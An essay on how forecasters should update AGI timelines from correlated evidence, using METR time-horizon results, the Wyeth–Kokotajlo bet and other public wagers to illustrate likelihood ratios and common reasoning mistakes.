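Five independent signs with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 32, enough to raise a 20% forecast to 89%. The combined ratio can be much smaller if the signs share a single cause, such as training on automatically checkable tasks working very well. In a made-up example, this training works well in 70% of worlds with AGI before 2030 and in 30% of the others. Each sign has an 88% chance of appearing where the training works well and an 8% chance where it doesn't, and the signs are otherwise unconnected. Each sign alone still has a ratio of 2 (64% against 32%), but all five together have a ratio of only 2.3. This is because they are evidence only that the training works well, and even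 knowing that for certain would give a ratio of just 70/30.

| Signs seen | Ratio if independent | Forecast | Ratio if they share the cause | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 2.3 | 36% |
| 5 | 32 | 89% | 2.3 | 37% |

The strongest signs seem to share this cause. According to 80,000 Hours, METR and many others have found that the amount of feedback a task gives is the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest, and writing proofs and writing programs both give plenty. METR also found fairly similar time horizons for mathematics and software.

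Taken separately, the mathematical results and METR's trend each had a likelihood ratio of about 2, and multiplying them would raise a 20% forecast to 50%. But someone who already knows about the proofs should also expect AI to do well on long software tasks, whenever AGI arrives. If she then gives METR's trend an 85% chance in an early world and a 70% chance in a late one, its ratio is only 1.2, and the two signs together raise her forecast to 38%.

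Larger models are another shared cause. Claude Mythos Preview raised an Anthropic index that blends many benchmarks by six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months, progress returned to its old rate. Wiblin attributes the jump to Mythos being a much bigger model, perhaps five times the size of its predecessors. One expensive training run can therefore improve coding, mathematics and factual recall at once, and these gains can be mistaken for separate signs.

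The discouraging signs also overlap. The failing café, the agents' poor judgement in research and the AI papers that the original researchers rejected all involve work where feedback is slow or disputed. A forecaster who treats them as independent evidence will end up too sceptical. Self-driving cars are less affected by this problem, but their record does little to distinguish the two hypotheses.

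Counting signs has the same problem as multiplying them. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* poses five questions, including whether AI can speed up its own development without more hardware and how much regulation will slow it. By its account, optimistic answers to three of them put the median forecast in 2026–29, and pessimistic answers to any two put it past 2040. Someone with three optimistic and two pessimistic answers would get both dates. The essay acknowledges that its questions are not independent, since continued growth in computing power would make self-improvement more plausible.

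### Between AGI and stagnation

AI is now very strong at mathematics and still weak at messy work. If the only possibilities are AGI before 2030 and stagnation, these two observations together look like good evidence for AGI, because such strong mathematics would be very unlikely under stagnation. The table adds a third possibility. Its numbers are invented, and it treats the two observations as independent within each row.

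| Possibility | Before | Chance of strong mathematics | Chance of weak messy work | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| AI excels at checkable work, and AGI comes later or never | 40% | 80% | 90% | 71% |
| Stagnation | 40% | 10% | 95% | 9% |

The evidence doesn't change the forecast of early AGI. If the forecaster had left out the middle row and assigned its 40% to stagnation, the same evidence would have raised her forecast from 20% to 51%.

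One participant in a 2025 LessWrong debate held a version of this middle view. The commenter thought that progress in language models was not about to stall but would not lead to AGI either, and that computing power, data and money would run out first. They expected METR's trend to continue while performance on real work fell further behind it, so that no model could do a day's work as a software engineer. Results since then look much like this. GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week on METR's tasks, while OpenAI's agents managed about two hours on the company's own research.

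Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast an even wider split. It predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the horizon would be more like hours or days.

Whether the middle possibility can last depends on how much training on checkable tasks improves everything else. Wiblin says outsiders still don't know this, four years after ChatGPT. If the spillover is weak, AI could become a superhuman programmer and remain mediocre at running a small business. If it is strong, more of the same training might be enough for AGI. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) points out that developers pay a chain of suppliers to build practice environments for skills such as using Excel, which would be a waste if models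 were about to learn on the job as people do. That is a fair argument against AGI within months, but a weaker one against AGI in 2029, because a company would want models it can sell in the meantime.

### Wyeth's bet

In spring 2025 Wyeth discussed his forecast with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Wyeth predicted no superhuman AI engineers before 2030, while Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of superhuman AI programmers by mid-2028. Kokotajlo then asked whether Wyeth expected METR's graph to plateau over the next year or rise at least fourfold.

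When the best horizon was about an hour, Wyeth expected it to plateau. He was more confident that it would not rise sixteenfold within two years, because he found it hard to picture a four-hour programming task that couldn't be done in one hour. Kokotajlo said that a plateau would significantly lengthen his timelines, and Wyeth said that if the trend continued, he would become very worried that AGI was near. The best horizon passed four hours in December 2025 and sixteen in May 2026, so both of Wyeth's predictions failed before their deadlines.

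Wyeth also bet Kokotajlo that time horizons would level off before reaching eight hours. He suspected that much of the recent progress was an illusion created by training for benchmarks, and he trusted METR to expose it by then. A prediction market on the bet favoured Kokotajlo.

That autumn, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 113 minutes, below GPT-5's 137. Wyeth thought it fair to say that he had predicted a slowdown, though he warned that this was one data point. A commenter replied that he was comparing different companies' models. Anthropic's own models had gone from 68 minutes to 80 to 113. METR later put Claude Opus 4.5 at almost five hours, and Wyeth wrote that he had been wrong and would probably lose.

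He thought he had gone wrong by underestimating how far reasoning models could improve, and by doubting that the methods behind text prediction would also work for learning by trial and error. He suspected that his expertise in the theory of universal AI was not much use for forecasting, and that optimism had stopped him from seeing AI companies as competent adversaries who could overcome the obstacles he was counting on. He still saw no very convincing original insights from language models, and he worried that he had changed his mind too much and that his early-2025 views would prove more accurate. But if he had to bet, he wrote, "the writing is on the wall".

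Claude Opus 4.6 settled the bet in February 2026, when METR first estimated its horizon at more than 14 hours, and Wyeth conceded. He had expected for a couple of months to lose, but the score still surprised him. He said he now believed that very short timelines were more likely than not, with a long tail of later dates, and that METR's number was not his only or even his main reason. He was moving to research that could produce results sooner and to work with more influence over the near future. Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly.

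#### Did he change his mind too much?

The score was uncertain. A commenter on *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI* called it obvious noise from a task set that had become too easy, and thought Claude Opus 4.6 was not much better than Opus 4.5. METR later lowered the figure to 12 hours, and to about 7 without its public tasks, which would have left the bet open. But Mythos passed 16 hours three months later, so Wyeth would have lost soon anyway.

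He had also written in 2025 that he would put short timelines at 75% or more if AI acted competently as an agent, and that a horizon beyond 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind. METR's tasks are tidier than realistic ones, so the evidence only partly met his condition. An estimate above 50% but below 75% is roughly what his rule implied.

Whether the evidence justified such a large change depends on his starting probability. Moving from 20% to 55% multiplies the odds by almost five, which is a lot given that METR's trend alone justifies a ratio of about 2 and much of the other evidence shares its cause. Moving from 35% to 55% multiplies the odds by only 2.3. His median in 2025 was in the 2030s, so either starting point is possible.

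A continuing trend was strong evidence against his theory that language models would soon stall. But he should have spread the probability he took from that theory across every alternative that predicted the trend, including the one in which AI keeps improving at checkable work and AGI comes in 2040. He did have reason to trust people like Kokotajlo more after they had predicted the trend better than he had, and the mathematical proofs later that year weakened the case for his reservation about original insights. He was right to move towards earlier dates, but by February the evidence better supported the view that early AGI was much more likely than he had thought than the view that it was more likely than not.

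### What moved other forecasters

OpenAI's first reasoning models led many people to expect AGI sooner around the start of 2025, but scepticism followed later that year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explained that scepticism, but later needed a note because many experts had suddenly begun to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

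By July 2026, Wiblin had sorted the year's evidence by how it changed his own forecast. Five developments made him expect AGI sooner:

- Useful agents arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed.
- AI companies' revenue grew even faster than expected.
- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its work.
- Mythos brought some abilities about three months ahead of schedule.
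- Long reasoning turned out to be cheaper than he had thought. He had worried that AI would soon cost more than the people it replaced, but a new analysis of METR's tasks put its cost at a steady 3% or so of the human cost.

AI's poor performance on messy work lengthened his timelines, but overall they shortened by about a year. In January he had found it plausible that AI research and development would be fully automated by 2029 or 2030, and by July he found 2028 plausible. He still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. This modest change seems about right despite five pieces of good news, because the first three largely reflect the same improvement in coding agents.

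METR's trend did a lot to change Wyeth's mind but did not change Wiblin's at all, because Wiblin had expected it to continue. That makes sense if he thought the trend would continue through 2026 whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2036.

Other people had expected progress and still underestimated it. On 14 January a forecaster who later joined METR predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be below roughly 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written about ten months before the deadline, the same forecaster called the software predictions much too conservative. METR's November results implied a horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is close to the top of the forecast range, so the January forecast was low but not absurd.

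The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by 80,000 Hours, wrote in March that "we no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". He considered timelines of one to four years consistent with existing trends. Losing this evidence against early AGI should raise a low forecast, but it need not make early AGI likely.

#### Evidence or definitions

The dates in these forecasts can't be compared directly because they are for different events. Wiblin's is for the full automation of AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is for AI that also excels at every other mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus's definition includes robotics, so good news about coding agents should move its date less than Wiblin's. Someone could therefore expect automated AI research in 2029 and the institute's AGI several years later without contradiction.

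A gap of two decades is too large to blame on definitions alone, at least for anyone who thinks automated research would quickly lead to everything else. Wiblin lists four uncertainties that divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from people who expect it 15 to 25 years from now:

- how many human skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help
- whether current methods can teach abilities that are still mostly missing, such as learning from few examples
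- how far training on checkable tasks improves other work
- whether automating research would speed it up much if computing power stayed scarce

These are all disagreements about how AI works, and agreeing on a definition would not settle them. He illustrates the last one with a researcher who said that a year's work from his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon. That is loosely a 365-fold gain in productivity, yet such improvements in tools have only kept AI progress roughly constant.

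People also disagree about how to extend the same graph. The AI Futures Project's model assumes by default that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. One reader, a physicist, called such curves "unphysical" and thought a plain exponential was the better default. Both curves can fit the measurements so far but give very different dates.

Some sceptics reject the trend altogether. *My AI Predictions for 2027* rests on the claim that language models will plateau because they are good at only one of the two kinds of human thinking. METR's results and the new proofs count against a general plateau. They count much less against sceptics who doubted only that models could do messy work.

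### Raising the bar and choosing the evidence

Sceptics make the first of two common mistakes when they demand a discovery, see one, and then decide that such discoveries never mattered. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in a proof about quantum computing. Its first answer was wrong, but after half an hour of corrections it produced a function that he would have called clever if a student had proposed it. Wyeth wrote that anything slightly more convincing would change his mind. He became less impressed when Aaronson added that the trick should have been obvious and that someone had since found a better one.

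Wyeth had learned something new about the example but kept the same standard, a proof of a conjecture that mathematicians cared about, so this wasn't raising the bar. Another participant had said at the time that even such proofs would show only that models were good theorem provers, not that they could automate research. That person can consistently be unimpressed by the proofs of 2026, but someone who used to ask for such proofs and adopted this view only after seeing them has to explain the change.

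Believers in early AGI can lower the bar in the same way, by treating an agent that passes its tests as an employee.

The second mistake is to count a sign only when it agrees with one's view. Suppose a forecaster at 20% follows ten independent signs, each with a ratio of 2 if it appears and ½ if it doesn't. If five appear, the ratios cancel and her forecast should stay at 20%. If she explains away the five that didn't appear, she ends up at 89%, and if she explains away the five that did, she ends up at 0.8%. The mistake is hard to notice because she may have a plausible excuse each time. Sonnet 4.5's low score and Opus 4.6's high one were both single noisy measurements, and anyone who dismissed one for that reason should have been equally wary of the other.

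### Written criteria, dates and bets

Writing the test down beforehand makes both mistakes easier to catch. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* did this for Anthropic's rather loose prediction of "powerful AI". It defined the prediction precisely enough that it could be proved wrong, gave it about a 6% chance of coming true, and described what would have to happen along the way. It gave Anthropic some credit for predicting anything at all, but said it would have been better to include intermediate steps.

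A test can be measurable and have a deadline, yet still fail to distinguish a world with AGI before 2030 from one without. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* proposed that if training runs of the same size took a quarter of the time by mid-2027, without a big improvement in chips, AI must be speeding up its own development. A commenter pointed out that a company could get the same result by using more chips at once.

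Bets penalise wrong forecasts, and the odds can show how much a result should count as evidence. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes a bet in which Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. Gold was therefore twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, a likelihood ratio of 2. No gold would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84. One commenter calculated that, to match these ratios, Christiano would risk 333 units of play money and Yudkowsky 37 if each started with 1,000. Yudkowsky would then have twice as much money as Christiano after a gold medal, and the two would be almost level otherwise. In July 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. This was modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view of AI progress, since he had also thought gold unlikely.

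A bet on several tasks tests general ability better if success on them doesn't all depend on the same cause. Matthew Barnett and a colleague offered even odds that no more than one of several events would happen by 2026, as recorded in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The list included a score of 80% on every part of one benchmark, a score of 90% on another, and a training run using a billion dollars' worth of hardware. A single improvement in training could produce both scores, which might be enough for them to lose the bet.

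In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing long programs without bugs and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Success at mathematics and coding alone would not be enough. Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he can expect to profit only if his chance of winning is at least 91%. But both stakes go to charity, and people make public bets for reasons other than profit, so the odds are only a rough guide to what either man believes.

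Some bets test a different disagreement from the one people have in mind. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, both bettors expected AI to develop more gradually than forecasts of AGI in 2027 implied, but one gave a crash about a 25% chance and the other 4%, because they disagreed about whether AI products had found lasting customers. In another exchange, someone forecast a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027. A reader offered 3:1 odds and proposed a collapse in employment as the test, but AI could have the ability by then while employers were still deciding how to use it.

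Wyeth and Kokotajlo's bet had a clear number and a trusted referee, and Wyeth conceded promptly when he lost. But the bet was about software tasks, and neither man had written down how much the result should change his AGI forecast. If Wyeth had recorded his initial probability and what it would be if he lost, he could have checked in February 2026 whether he was updating too far.
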